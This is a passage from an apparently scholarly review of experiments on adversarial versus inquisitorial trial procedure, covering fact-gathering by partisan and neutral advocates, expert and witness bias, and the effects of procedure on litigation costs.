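Damaska's last objection was that neither version of the experiment resembled an inquisitorial trial. He thought the essential feature of such a trial was a judge who develops the evidence herself, and that without this its possible advantages disappear too. Thibaut and his colleagues knew their judges were too passive, but believed that using a single presenter was still a considerable step toward the inquisitorial model.

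This is the strongest objection to treating the experiment as a test of Fuller's claim. Fuller worried about theories that a judge forms while leading an inquiry, but the students got their expectation from the experimenters and led no inquiry. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that people who already expect guilt are less likely to act on that expectation in a close case if two opposed speakers sum up the facts.

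### The effect of speaking last

The team's study of presentation order shows how much such results can depend on an experiment's design. Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli used a case much like the tavern fight, and varied which side went first and whether each side began with its weaker or stronger facts. They found that whatever the judges heard last had the most influence. This would favor the defense if the prosecution always had to present its evidence first.

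Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, argued that this research did not follow courtroom procedure closely enough. When he kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of witnesses and testimony, he found the opposite effect, with what came first having the advantage. Spottswood thinks that early evidence usually has more influence because people remember it better and interpret later facts to fit the theory they have formed. He thinks the last evidence matters more when people have to decide immediately after hearing a lot of difficult material. American prosecutors speak both first and last, so they may benefit either way.

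### Buying facts for a client or for the court

The team next tested whether partisan advocates search harder for evidence. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys in another version of the tavern case. Two friends, Adams and Zemp, had been gambling heavily together. Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass.

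The students sat in separate cubicles and had five chances to buy facts about the case from the experimenter. Each fact cost points, and later facts cost more than earlier ones, just as a lawyer usually has to work harder to find each new fact. The students believed their remaining points would partly determine their pay. After buying, they chose which facts to send to the judge.

Half of the students were client-centered advocates, who were told to advance one party's interests and believed that part of their pay depended on winning. The other half were court-centered advocates, whose job was to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible" and whose pay did not depend on the result. Every student learned which kind of advocate was on the other side. The experimenters controlled what the students found, so that 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts they bought favored their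 side. Court-centered advocates had no side, so for them the experimenters counted the facts that favored one of the parties.

The table shows the average number of facts each student bought, combining those who faced the two kinds of opponent.

| Facts favoring the advocate's side | Client-centered advocates | Court-centered advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

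Client-centered advocates bought significantly more facts than court-centered ones only when the evidence was against their client. Lind and colleagues' explanation is that a court-centered advocate can stop once she is confident that she understands the case, but a client-centered advocate needs enough facts to win, and finding them takes much longer if three out of four facts hurt her client.

Lind and colleagues were testing Freedman's claim that the adversary system maximizes the chance that all relevant facts will come out. Their results support him only for advocates with weak cases. The court-centered students also kept buying facts, although they lost points with each purchase and had no verdict to win. The investigator in Dewatripont and Tirole's model would not have searched at all on those terms. But the students had to follow their instructions for only one session, and similar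 instructions may not keep a salaried official motivated for twenty years.

### What the judge would have received

Client-centered advocates sent the judge almost nothing that hurt their side. Lind and colleagues measured this with an index that is near 0 when an advocate passes on the same mix of facts she found and approaches 1 as she leaves out more of the unfavorable ones. The averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 for client-centered advocates and from 0.01 to 0.15 for court-centered advocates. The experiment had no disclosure rules, so it shows what partisans do when they are free to withhold evidence.

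Client-centered advocates sent slightly more unfavorable facts when their opponent was also client-centered. Lind and colleagues suspected that the keenest advocates misread some bad facts as good ones. Students who overestimated the share of favorable facts did tend to send a less one-sided selection. Diamond and Zeisel suggest more simply that an advocate who expects her opponent to reveal a bad fact may prefer to reveal it first. Defense lawyers often do this by asking their own clients about their criminal records.

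Lind and colleagues combined the students into pairs to see what a judge would receive from both sides together. A pair of client-centered advocates represented an adversarial system, and a pair of court-centered advocates represented an inquisitorial one. A mixed pair had one of each, like the partisan defense lawyer and the court-centered prosecutor in a German criminal court. In the rows for mixed pairs, the first figure in each split is the client-centered advocate's share.

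| Advocates | Split of the facts they found | Split of the facts they sent | Different facts sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both court-centered | 50–50 | about 50–50 | 19.8 |
| Both court-centered | 25–75 | about 25–75 | 19.9 |
| Both client-centered | 50–50 | about 50–50 | 18.8 |
| Both client-centered | 25–75 | about 36–64 | 18.1 |
| One of each | 50–50 | 60–40 | 20.3 |
| One of each | 25–75 | about 33–67 | 20.3 |
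| One of each | 75–25 | 88–12 | 19.3 |

The number of different facts that reached the judge did not differ significantly between systems. This is weak evidence that the systems are equal, because each row averages only five to ten pairs, and an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate difference. But the result does not support the idea that two partisans give the judge more facts, since the adversarial pairs sent slightly fewer than the others.

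The number of facts each student bought explains most of the shift from 25–75 to 36–64. When both advocates were client-centered, the one with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average and the one with the strong case bought 17. If each sent only the facts that helped, the judge would get about 6.9 facts for the weaker side and 12.8 for the stronger one, a split of 35–65. If both had bought the same number, the split would have stayed at 25–75. The adversarial pairs bought only slightly more facts in total than the court-centered pairs, 44.5 compared with 42.5, but the side with the weaker case did more of the searching.

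### Correcting a misleading sample

Lind and colleagues saw this shift as a protection against sampling error. The evidence that investigators happen to find first may not represent the whole. Suppose eight people saw the fight, and four of their accounts help Adams while four hurt him. If the police find one helpful witness and three harmful ones, the evidence appears to split 25–75 when the true split is 50–50. Two court-centered advocates who are satisfied with that evidence will pass it on unchanged. A lawyer who has to win for Adams has a strong reason to keep looking, and a split of 36–64 would bring the judge closer to the truth.

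But if six of the eight accounts hurt Adams, the first impression was accurate, and 36–64 makes his case look better than it is, as Lind and colleagues admit in a footnote. The distortion is worse if seven of the eight hurt him, because the first four witnesses already made his case look too strong and the lawyers then make it look stronger still. Adversarial pairs moved uneven evidence toward balance whether or not that made it more accurate. They would therefore correct more error than they cause only if cases tend to be closer than they first appear. This may be true of lawsuits that neither side is willing to settle, but it seems less likely for criminal charges if prosecutors drop most of their weak cases.

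The experiment can't show that any correction took place. The experimenters kept the share of favorable facts at 25 percent however long a student searched, so there was no hidden evidence that would have made the two sides more even. The move to 36–64 was a distortion relative to the facts the students could find.

In a real case, a longer search could correct a misleading sample without anyone hiding facts. Suppose the evidence as a whole is balanced, but the first eight facts split 2–6 and the next sixteen split 8–8. An honest investigator who found all 24 would report a split of 10–14, or about 42–58. The partisan is useful because she has a motive to keep looking after a bad start. Withholding the unfavorable facts does not help correct the sample, so this result is also compatible with Frankel's disclosure rule.

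Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) reached a similar result with a formal model in which each party offers the court its own interpretation of the evidence. When the court can't perfectly judge which interpretation is more likely to be right, its decisions are biased toward the party with the less likely, more extreme interpretation.

In a criminal trial, the side with the weaker case may be the prosecution. If the students' figures applied to an innocent defendant with 75 percent of the facts in his favor, two client-centered lawyers would leave the judge with a split of only 64–36 in his favor. A mixed arrangement, with a client-centered defense lawyer and a court-centered prosecutor, would make the split 88–12. A defendant with only 25 percent of the facts in his favor would do slightly better with two client-centered lawyers, at 36 percent, than under the mixed arrangement, at 33 percent.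 Lind and colleagues therefore suggest the mixed arrangement for a society that wants to give defendants a constant advantage. These figures count against the argument that partisan prosecutors protect the innocent, though they assume that a prosecutor with a duty to both sides carries it out as faithfully as the students did.

### Lawyers with many cases

The shift toward balance depends on the advocate with the weaker case searching harder. Diamond and Zeisel doubt that a busy lawyer would do this. Each student had a single case, but an overworked public defender has many. If the early evidence in one case looks bad, she may try for a good plea bargain and spend her time on clients she has a better chance of helping. Diamond and Zeisel do not consider this problem a limit of laboratory research, since an experimenter could easily give each student a series of cases.

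If the weaker side searches less, partisan advocacy makes the imbalance in the evidence worse. Suppose the public defender finds only 10 facts, a quarter of them favorable to the defendant, while her opponent finds 17, three quarters of them favorable to his side. If each presents only the helpful facts, the judge hears 2.5 for the defendant and 12.75 against him, a split of about 16–84. Two court-centered advocates who both searched as little as the defender would have reported a split of 25–75. So the finding that seems to support the adversarial process most also depends on equality of arms.

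Diamond and Zeisel also object to the inquisitorial procedures in the team's book, calling some of them "parodies of the real world." Their example is a judge who gets information only by questioning the parties and decides for himself when he has heard enough. This judge is more dominant than a real continental judge, while the judges in the 1972 experiment were more passive than a real one. We can't infer from either error which system a more realistic version would have favored, but Diamond and Zeisel are right that the team was comparing extremes. They add that the best arrangement may lie somewhere between the two extremes.

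### Testing a theory or comparing courts

Lind and Walker replied to criticism of this kind in 1979. According to Anderson and Hayden's *Questions of Validity and Drawing Conclusions from Simulation Studies in Procedural Justice* (1980), they argued that the experiments test a theory, so they need to contain the theory's variables but don't have to copy a real court. Anderson and Hayden find this inconsistent, because members of the same group were using such results to recommend changes in real procedures. They also point out that an experiment can't reveal the effect of something that never varies in it. If a theory holds for accident cases but not for contract cases, researchers who study only accident cases will never find out. The experiments on bias, order and fact-gathering all used much the same tavern fight.

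The experiments are fairly good tests of a theory. The 1973 study shows that telling people to win changes which facts they hand over and, when their case is weak, how long they search. Damaska's complaint about the missing right answer applies less to this study, because the experimenters knew exactly which mix of facts each student had found and could measure how the student changed it. But nobody judged the case afterward, and all the facts were true, so the study could not measure whether partisans help a judge catch a false statement or reach a correct verdict. The team's separate studies of which procedures people consider fair don't measure that either.

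Damaska proposed an experiment that would compare judges' findings with known facts. Researchers would script and film an event, such as a killing by a drunken driver, and list every fact a viewer could observe. Witnesses would watch the film, and the researchers could add a false witness to see how far a lie distorted the findings. Before the trial, some judges would see other clips that gave them a mistaken idea of what usually happens in such situations. In one version of the trial, the judge would question the witnesses, perhaps after reading a short file. In the other, lawyers would prepare and question them. Each judge would submit detailed findings instead of a verdict of guilty or not guilty, and the researchers would check those findings against the film.

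He expected trouble finding suitable people because few Americans had experience of both questioning witnesses and deciding cases, and few continental lawyers could cross-examine in the American manner. His scoring is also a problem because it would compare accuracy only on facts that came out under both procedures. He suspected that lawyers who control the questioning leave relevant facts out, but his score would ignore a fact that only the judge's questions had brought out. The researchers would also have to count how many of the facts in the film each procedure missed.

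## Later experiments in which the right answer is known

Damaska's film would have been expensive to make and hard to score. Economists found it cheaper to invent disputes over money, decide in advance who deserved it, and give some participants information that others lacked. They could then check every verdict against the known correct answer.

### A damaging fact and a clue to it

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) compared the two procedures in an experiment in which two parties disputed a sum before a referee. The party who should lose, "Mr. Wrong," knew a fact that would discredit his case. His opponent was "Mr. Right." In the adversarial version, the parties developed and presented all the facts, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry, and the parties were only witnesses with a stake in the result. Albertazzi,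 Ploner and Vaccari (2024) note in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* that anyone who embellished or falsified information lost everything they could have earned. Mr. Wrong therefore had much more to fear from a direct question than from keeping quiet.

When only Mr. Wrong knew the damaging fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. The adversarial procedure did better on both measures when Mr. Right had a clue to what Mr. Wrong was hiding.

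Suppose a woman buys a house from a seller who doesn't tell her that the cellar floods every spring. If she sues over something else and has never heard of the flooding, her lawyer has no reason to ask about the cellar. An official with no case to argue may question the seller broadly about the condition of the house. But if the buyer has noticed fresh paint up to knee height on the cellar walls, she has a clue and a strong motive to pursue it. An official who controls the questioning may think the paint unimportant and move on. This is a plausible explanation of the reversal, though the reversal doesn't prove it.

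### When nobody finds the fact

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, a working paper that became a 2004 article, separately examined disputes in which the decisive fact never came out. Shin had predicted that adversarial judges would do better in these cases, because they could hold a party's silence against it if that party was likely to have evidence. The referees did not reason that way, and the inquisitorial referees were more accurate.

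Adversarial referees were more inclined to divide the money equally, which fits Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction that adversarial procedure would favor middling outcomes. Splitting the money is a reasonable response to complete uncertainty. If one party deserves all of a $100 stake and the referee thinks each is equally likely to be that party, splitting gives the wrong party $50, while guessing gives the wrong party either nothing or $100, which also averages $50. But if she has reason to be 70 percent sure of one side, awarding that side everything gives the wrong party only $30 on average, so a referee who still splits the money is ignoring what she has learned.

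These results weaken Shin's argument more than they weaken the case for the adversarial process. A legal system could try to build the inference from silence into its rules on the burden of proof, so that judges need not work it out for themselves.

### Two experts who both know the answer

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, used mathematics problems from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Their 324 participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each problem. They gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. A control group worked alone. Everyone else first heard from two "experts," fellow participants who had seen the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every person who answered correctly, and the other for every person who answered wrongly. The solvers knew this but didn't know which expert was which.

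The table shows how much various arrangements raised a solver's chance of a correct answer, compared with working alone.

| What the solvers received | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Statements from two opposed experts | 14 |
| The same, with a $1 penalty for every lie | 51 |
| The same, with a $15 penalty for every lie | 56 |
| The same, with a 50% chance that the experimenter corrects any lies | 23 |
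| The same, with a 50% chance of correction and a $1 penalty if caught | 46 |
| Statements and reasons from two opposed experts, with no penalty | 44 |

Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that competition by itself induces enough honesty to improve decisions, but their evidence is thin. The margin of error on the 14-point gain just includes zero, and solvers in that group did not earn significantly more money than people working alone. The benefit came from problems on which both experts gave the true answer, which raised the chance of a correct choice by 37 points. Solvers seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed must be right, and this was nearly always true, since both experts lied only twice. But when both told the truth, the expert who was paid to mislead had chosen not to, so the benefit came from cases in which the experts were not really competing.

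Penalties, even small ones, made a much larger difference. With eleven solvers, a successful liar could gain $5.50 and lose only $1, yet the $1 penalty worked nearly as well as the $15 one. In those two conditions, however, the experimenter knew about every lie and punished it automatically. Courts are closer to the condition in which a liar had a 50 percent chance of being caught, and the chance is probably much lower for a partisan expert who shades an opinion without saying anything provably false.

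The last row is the study's best evidence for the adversarial process. Each expert could give reasons and answer the other's reasons, up to three times. One expert always told the truth and the other always lied, so the solvers could never rely on the two agreeing. The solvers still improved by 44 points, because they could work out for themselves which reasons were sound. In another condition, the experimenter corrected every lie before the solvers saw it, which is roughly like having a neutral expert who never errs. The gain there was 54 points, so open argument between an honest expert and a liar produced most of the improvement that came from guaranteed truth.

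That result fits the earlier finding that a correct answer tends to win a discussion when people can demonstrate that it is correct, so the result may not carry over to a dispute between two psychiatrists about what a defendant understood. The solvers also varied in ability, and *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) found that competing testimony alone did not bring unsophisticated people up to the level of sophisticated ones. Neither experiment included a judge who could question the experts herself, so neither compares adversarial with inquisitorial procedure.

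### Adding a second partisan

Albertazzi and colleagues asked what a judge gains from hearing a second partisan when the first already knows the truth. They put 192 students at the University of Trento into groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round a computer drew a whole number between −100 and 100, usually not far from zero, and showed it to two of the students, who acted as advisers. The third student had to guess whether the number was positive or negative. One adviser earned 800 points more if the guess was "positive," and the other earned 800 more if it was "negative." An adviser could report a false number but lost about 8.3 points for every unit by which it differed from the true one, or 167 points for a difference of 20.

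In half of the sessions only one adviser reported, and in the rest both did.

| | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| Average distance of reports from the truth | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Wrong guesses | 27.8% | 26.0% |

Without any advice, the students would have guessed wrong half the time. Advice from a single partisan, whose bias everyone knew, reduced the error rate to 28 percent, and adding an opponent barely changed it. Each of the two advisers exaggerated about as much as the single one had, so the total cost of lying roughly doubled. When both advisers reported numbers with the same sign, the students nearly always followed them. When the signs differed, the students chose "negative" 51 percent of the time, about what they would have done by choosing at random.

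This result is weaker evidence against the truth-finding defense than it looks, because the design leaves out most of what an opponent is supposed to contribute. Both advisers knew the number from the start, so neither had to look for anything. They couldn't question each other or give reasons. The experiment tests only whether contradiction is useful by itself, and in this case it was barely useful.

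The related experiments that Albertazzi and colleagues review had mixed results. Battaglini and colleagues (2019) and Minozzi and Woon (2019) likewise found that a second expert did not lead to better decisions when lying carried no penalty. Agranov and colleagues (2023) studied sellers who knew the quality of their own products, and found that competition made the sellers lie more often and the buyers more trusting. But in an experiment by Sheth (2021), where people could withhold information but not falsify it, competition increased disclosure and left the people who relied on the information better off.

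When Jin and colleagues (2021) tested Milgrom and Roberts's argument about silence with a single sender who could stay silent but not lie, some of the information stayed hidden. People are not suspicious enough of silence, and Milgrom and Roberts expected an opponent to help in that situation.

### Spending, settlement and care

All of these experiments begin with a dispute that has already reached the decision-maker. A procedure might also affect how much the parties spend, whether they settle and how careful people are to avoid causing harm. Economists have studied these effects with a contest model of litigation in which the outcome depends on both the parties' spending and the judge's own evidence.

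Let D be the damages at stake and w the weight the court gives to evidence the judge finds herself. The weight w is low in an adversarial court and high in an inquisitorial one. The party that should win is either a careful defendant or the victim of a careless one. It does win unless the other side outspends it by more than w. Each side pays its own costs, whoever wins.

Suppose D = 100 and w = 0. Neither side can spend a predictable amount, because the other could then spend slightly more and win. In equilibrium, each spends a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Together they spend an average of 100, equal to the damages, and the rightful party wins only half the time.

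Now suppose w = 50. The wrongful party has to spend more than 50 to have any chance of winning, so half of the time it spends nothing, and otherwise it spends between 50 and 100. The rightful party spends nothing half of the time and otherwise spends between 0 and 50. It wins the 50 percent of cases in which the wrongful party spends nothing, and half of the 25 percent in which both parties spend. Its chance of winning is therefore 62.5 percent, while average total spending falls to 50.

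For any w between 0 and D, total spending is

D − w,

and the rightful party wins with probability

½ + ½(w/D)².

More weight on the judge's evidence makes trials cheaper and more accurate in this model, but only because the model assumes that her evidence always favors the rightful party. If it instead favors the right side with probability r, and both parties can see which side it favors, then with w = 50 the rightful party wins 62.5 percent of the time when the judge's evidence is right and 37.5 percent when it is wrong. The rightful party's overall chance of winning is 0.375 + 0.25r, so if r is one half, her inquiry adds nothing to accuracy. Fuller and Langbein disagreed about the value of r, and a model that sets it at 1 can't show that judges find the truth.

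The model is more informative about costs. A team of economists tested it in 2022 with 234 students in Lausanne, who played doctors and patients in malpractice disputes over 100 units of an experimental currency. The judge's evidence had a weight of 20 in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one. Doctors could pay to take care, which reduced the risk of harm from 50 to 10 percent. In some rounds, the doctor and patient could settle before trial.

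| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted spending per party | 40 | 15 |
| Actual spending per party, settlement not allowed | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Cases settled, where allowed | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Careful doctors, settlement not allowed | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| Careful doctors, settlement allowed | 50.2% | 56.8% |

People spent less in the inquisitorial version, though in both versions they spent more than the model predicted. They spent even more when a trial followed a failed settlement, perhaps because the failure annoyed them or because the toughest bargainers were the ones left. More cases settled in the adversarial version, where avoiding a trial saved the two parties an expected 80 in total, compared with 30 in the inquisitorial version.

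Careful doctors won more often in the inquisitorial version, as the rules nearly guaranteed. Adversarial verdicts were still more accurate than predicted, partly because patients with weak cases spent less than patients with strong ones. Careless doctors, however, spent more than careful ones, much like the client-centered law students who searched hardest when the facts were unfavorable.

The evidence on care is weaker than it looks from the percentages alone. The difference is statistically significant only where settlement was not allowed, and it loses significance once the analysis controls for each doctor's cost of care. The differences also don't match the theory. Without settlement, care should have been worthwhile at any cost below 42 in the adversarial version and below 47 in the inquisitorial one. The doctors' costs ran from 20 to 90 in steps of 10, so none fell between those limits,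 and the model predicts the same behavior under both procedures. With settlement, the limits are 26 and 41, which implies a gap of 25 percentage points, but the actual gap was under 7.

### Who knows what to ask about

The best guide to which procedure will do better is who knows what to ask about. In the experiment by Block and his colleagues, the ranking of the two procedures reversed when Mr. Right received a clue, although the parties' motives stayed the same. The truth-finding defense relies mostly on motive, but a party who badly wants to win gains little from the right to question witnesses if he doesn't know there is anything to find. The Trento experiment is consistent with this, since its advisers were as opposed as any litigants but had nothing to discover.

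Only one experiment shows the reversal, and it compared just two ways of distributing information. Still, it suggests that the choice of procedure should depend on the kind of case. Two companies that negotiated a contract together usually have a good idea of what the other is hiding. A patient who was unconscious during an operation may have no idea what the surgeon is hiding, and might do better if an official questioned the surgeon, especially if the official knows what tends to go wrong in surgery.

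Rules can also supply the clue. A defense lawyer who reads in the prosecution's file that a witness gave two different descriptions of the attacker has good reason to ask about it. Frankel's proposal to make lawyers disclose unfavorable evidence would give opponents similar clues. In this experiment, the adversarial procedure did better only when the opponent already had some idea of what to look for, which gives some reason to doubt his critics' fear that such a duty would undermine the adversarial process.

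## How a partisan role changes lawyers, witnesses and experts

The client-centered law students who bought facts about Adams and Zemp held back the ones that hurt their side, but they couldn't change the facts on the experimenter's list. The truth-finding defense relies on a similar assumption that real lawyers choose what evidence to show and argue about what it means, but don't change the witness's memory or the expert's measurements. The other side can then still use them. If a lawyer's questions change what a witness says, or an expert's client affects what she measures, an opponent who later examines that evidence gets only the altered version.

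### Witnesses to a filmed fight

Five years after Damaska proposed mock trials about a filmed event, the psychologists Blair Sheppard and Neil Vidmar used a film to test this assumption. They published two experiments in 1980, one with 52 student witnesses and the other with 51. Each witness watched a film of a fight and had an interview with another student, who played a lawyer. Some of the lawyers represented a client and others were neutral. A week after watching the film, the witnesses testified about the fight.

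In both experiments, witnesses whose interviewer had a client tended to slant their testimony in that client's favor. Sheppard and Vidmar also measured the lawyers' Machiavellianism, or readiness to manipulate other people. Partisan lawyers who scored low on it often ended up with testimony that hurt their own clients. The lawyer's role also affected people who judged the case without having seen the film, because the slanted testimony changed their impression of the facts and their view of who was responsible.

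Sheppard and Vidmar thought that trained lawyers would have a larger effect than students. But each witness met only one lawyer before testifying, so the experiments can't show what happens when the other side also interviews the witness. The experiments also measured testimony, which can change even if memory doesn't. For example, the barmaid in the tavern case might say that the defendant "smashed" the bottle over the other man's head, a word she picked up from the prosecutor. If she has only borrowed the word, the defense lawyer can recover her original account by asking what she saw, but that won't work if she now remembers a harder blow.

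In 1983, Vidmar and Nancy Laird left out the partisan interview. The witnesses learned only which side had called them, but their testimony still leaned toward that side. A ban on rehearsing testimony, like Germany's, would not prevent this. Having the court call all the witnesses might, because neither side would then call any.

### Advocates who come to believe their own case

Experiments suggest that many lawyers who slant a case for the jury fail to see it clearly themselves. This is adversarial bias, the tendency of people with a partisan role to come to believe their own side's case. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned 391 American law students to speak for the government, speak for the defendant or play a justice in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. Afterward, the students predicted how the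 real court would rule. Half of the government's lawyers expected the government to win, compared with 20 percent of the defendant's lawyers and 40 percent of the justices.

Most of these students had known their role for 40 minutes or less, but a group that had known it for five days showed about the same gap. Reminding students to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference. Spamann notes that a gap of 30 percentage points could arise even if 70 percent of the students were unbiased.

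Paying people for accuracy doesn't remove the bias either. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, asked 149 students in Bonn to imagine working as interns for the prosecution or the defense in a theft case. The students outlined a closing argument and then predicted what a panel of real judges had decided, with €5 for a correct answer. By then their role was over, and they gained nothing by favoring its side. Students assigned to the prosecution still predicted a conviction 14 percentage points more often than those assigned to the defense. In a second experiment, Engel and Glöckner raised the reward to €100, about ten hours' pay for a research assistant, and the bias did not shrink.

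The students had rated similar pieces of evidence in unrelated stories beforehand, which let Engel and Glöckner measure how the ratings changed. The students mostly played down whatever conflicted with their side's account. One witness was 95 percent sure he saw the accused man hurrying out of the office at 7:15. Another saw him at 8:00 at a school a 45-to-50-minute drive away. A student arguing for the defense might trust the first witness less, while one arguing for the prosecution might decide that the driving time proves little. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, call this process coherence-based reasoning. People adjust their view of each piece of evidence until the pieces fit together, and their role can determine which story the evidence fits.

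The legal scholar Dan Simon has also studied what people with a partisan role think of their opponents. In an early experiment, 300 people investigated whether a university student had cheated. Some worked for the prosecution, some for the defense and some for the judge and both parties. All had instructions to be fair, but the two partisan groups reached opposing conclusions, with the neutral group in between (O'Sullivan, 2008, *The Legal System's Structure and Objectivity*). The partisans also distrusted the other side's investigator and expected the other side to distrust them.

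In *The Adversarial Mindset*, Simon, Ahn and colleagues (2020) gave participants deliberately ambiguous evidence about an employee who might have stolen money. Participants representing the employee found the evidence more favorable to him than those representing the employer did, an effect the researchers call the myside bias. Each side also thought its opponent's view was more extreme than it was, which they call the otherside bias. However, according to Temple Law School's summary, participants were much less biased when they estimated how a neutral authority would see the case. They seem to have known, at least partly, that their own view was slanted.

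In the 2025 review *The Adversarial Bias*, Simon argues that a partisan role affects people's emotions and motives as well as their reading of the evidence, and that the resulting harm outweighs the benefits of combative lawyering. The experiments support the first claim better than the second. Their participants are students and members of the public who take a role for an hour, not practicing lawyers, and the experiments do not measure what a committed advocate contributes. A lawyer who believes in a weak case may search harder for evidence, and the truth-finding defense depends on that kind of effort.

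### Experts who score the same files

Experts are supposed to give the court an honest opinion whoever pays them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The experts first received free training in two instruments for assessing how dangerous an offender is. The PCL-R rates psychopathic traits from 0 to 40 and requires a good deal of judgment, while the Static-99R is more standardized. Three weeks later, the experts returned for what they thought was paid consulting on a large legal case. A lawyer talked to each of them for about 15 minutes, posing as a prosecutor to some and as a defense lawyer to the others. They then scored the same offenders from the same files.

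Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave higher scores than those who thought they worked for the defense. The largest difference between the two groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ.

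On the PCL-R, the average gap between prosecution and defense experts was about three points. Murrie and colleagues also paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, as a trial might. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29 percent of the pairs, when ordinary disagreement should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 percent. The gaps on the Static-99R were smaller. The experts later saw how their scores compared, but they tended to think that other kinds of experts were the ones vulnerable to bias, with older and younger experts suspecting each other.

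Murrie stressed that not every expert was biased (Association for Psychological Science, *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*). The experts also worked from files, without meeting the offenders. But the pattern resembles the one in real cases. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier research in which the state's experts reported much higher PCL-R scores than the defense's at hearings on whether to confine sexual offenders after their sentences.

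Experts can also slant how they report a result without changing the score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarizes a survey of 109 evaluators on how they report the Static-99R. Those who usually worked for the defense were more likely to favor ways of reporting a score that make the risk sound as low as possible.

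The evidence is less consistent for other kinds of expert opinion. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave a German child abuse case to 159 psychologists and students who knew how to assess a witness's credibility. The participants knew they were in a study and played experts hired by the defense, the alleged victim's side or the court. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants working for the defense emphasized evidence against the child's statement more than those working for the alleged victim's side did. A structured method for comparing rival explanations did not reduce this difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier experiment in which letters from the two sides did not bias the participants.

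Murrie and colleagues assigned experts to sides at random, so their experiment does not capture the partisanship that arises when lawyers choose their experts and experts choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Most would work for anyone, 42 would refuse everyone, 18 would work for the defense but not the prosecution, and none would work for the prosecution but not the defense. The 18 were, on average, more opposed to the death penalty than the psychologists who would work for anyone.

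### When opposite biases cancel

Defenders of the adversarial process can reply that bias on one side does little harm if the other side has the opposite bias. Molnar (2024), in *The Epistemic Potential of Adversarial Cooperation*, argues that groups reason best when some members are biased toward a hypothesis and others against it, rather than when everyone is neutral. Opposing biases work well for arguments, which a judge can check for herself, but less well for testimony and expert scores, because she relies on them for facts she can't check.

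Opposite biases in expert scores cancel if they are equally strong and the judge gives both experts equal weight. The experiment by Murrie and colleagues shows a gap of about three points between the sides, but it doesn't show how much each side contributes. Spamann makes the same point about his law students, whose bias could be entirely on one side. Suppose an offender's correct PCL-R score is 28, and a score of 30 or more marks him as dangerous. The table shows three ways the gap could arise, and what a judge would conclude if she averaged the scores or gave the prosecution's expert 80 percent of the weight.

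| Source of the three-point gap | Prosecution's score | Defense's score | Equal weight | 80% weight on the prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both experts, equally | 29.5 | 26.5 | 28.0 | 28.9 |
| Prosecution's expert only | 31.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| Defense's expert only | 28.0 | 25.0 | 26.5 | 27.4 |

There is reason to worry that jurors give the two sides' experts unequal weight. Pacific Standard mentions other research by Murrie and Boccaccini suggesting that jurors in such cases doubt the defense's experts more than the state's.

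Biases that cancel on average across trials can also fail to cancel in a particular trial. If half of the experts on each side shift their scores three points toward their own side and the other half are unbiased, the average gap is again three points. But in half of all trials only one of the two experts will be biased, and the average of the two scores will be 1.5 points too high or too low.

A judge who knew the size of each bias could subtract it. The judge in Emons and Fluet's model can do this only because exaggeration costs the parties money. But shifting a score costs nothing to an expert who sincerely believes it, and she may not know that she has done so.

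Opposing biases are even harder to cancel out when one side investigates first. Until 2011, most Swiss cantons gave criminal investigations to a neutral examining judge. A new code then gave them to the prosecutor who would later argue the case. In *Role-induced bias in criminal prosecutions* (2018), Egli Anthonioz, Schweizer and colleagues tested the difference between these two roles on 284 Swiss students, who read about a stolen handbag and chose three of six leads to follow. The researchers told the students playing prosecutors to look for incriminating and exonerating facts with equal care.

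| Role | Leads likely to incriminate the suspect | Would check for other suspects | Final view that he was guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 45% | 60% | 42% |
| Examining judge | 41% | 68% | 34% |
| Defense lawyer | 38% | 68% | 25% |

Guilty verdicts differed significantly across the three roles, but differences in the overall choice of leads narrowly missed statistical significance. The verdicts of prosecutors and examining judges did not differ significantly once the analysis controlled for other factors. These results are weak evidence that Switzerland made its investigations less balanced. Still, even a small difference in the choice of leads could be hard to undo. If a prosecutor doesn't look for another suspect, a defense lawyer who takes up that lead months later may find that witnesses have moved away and a shop has erased its security footage.

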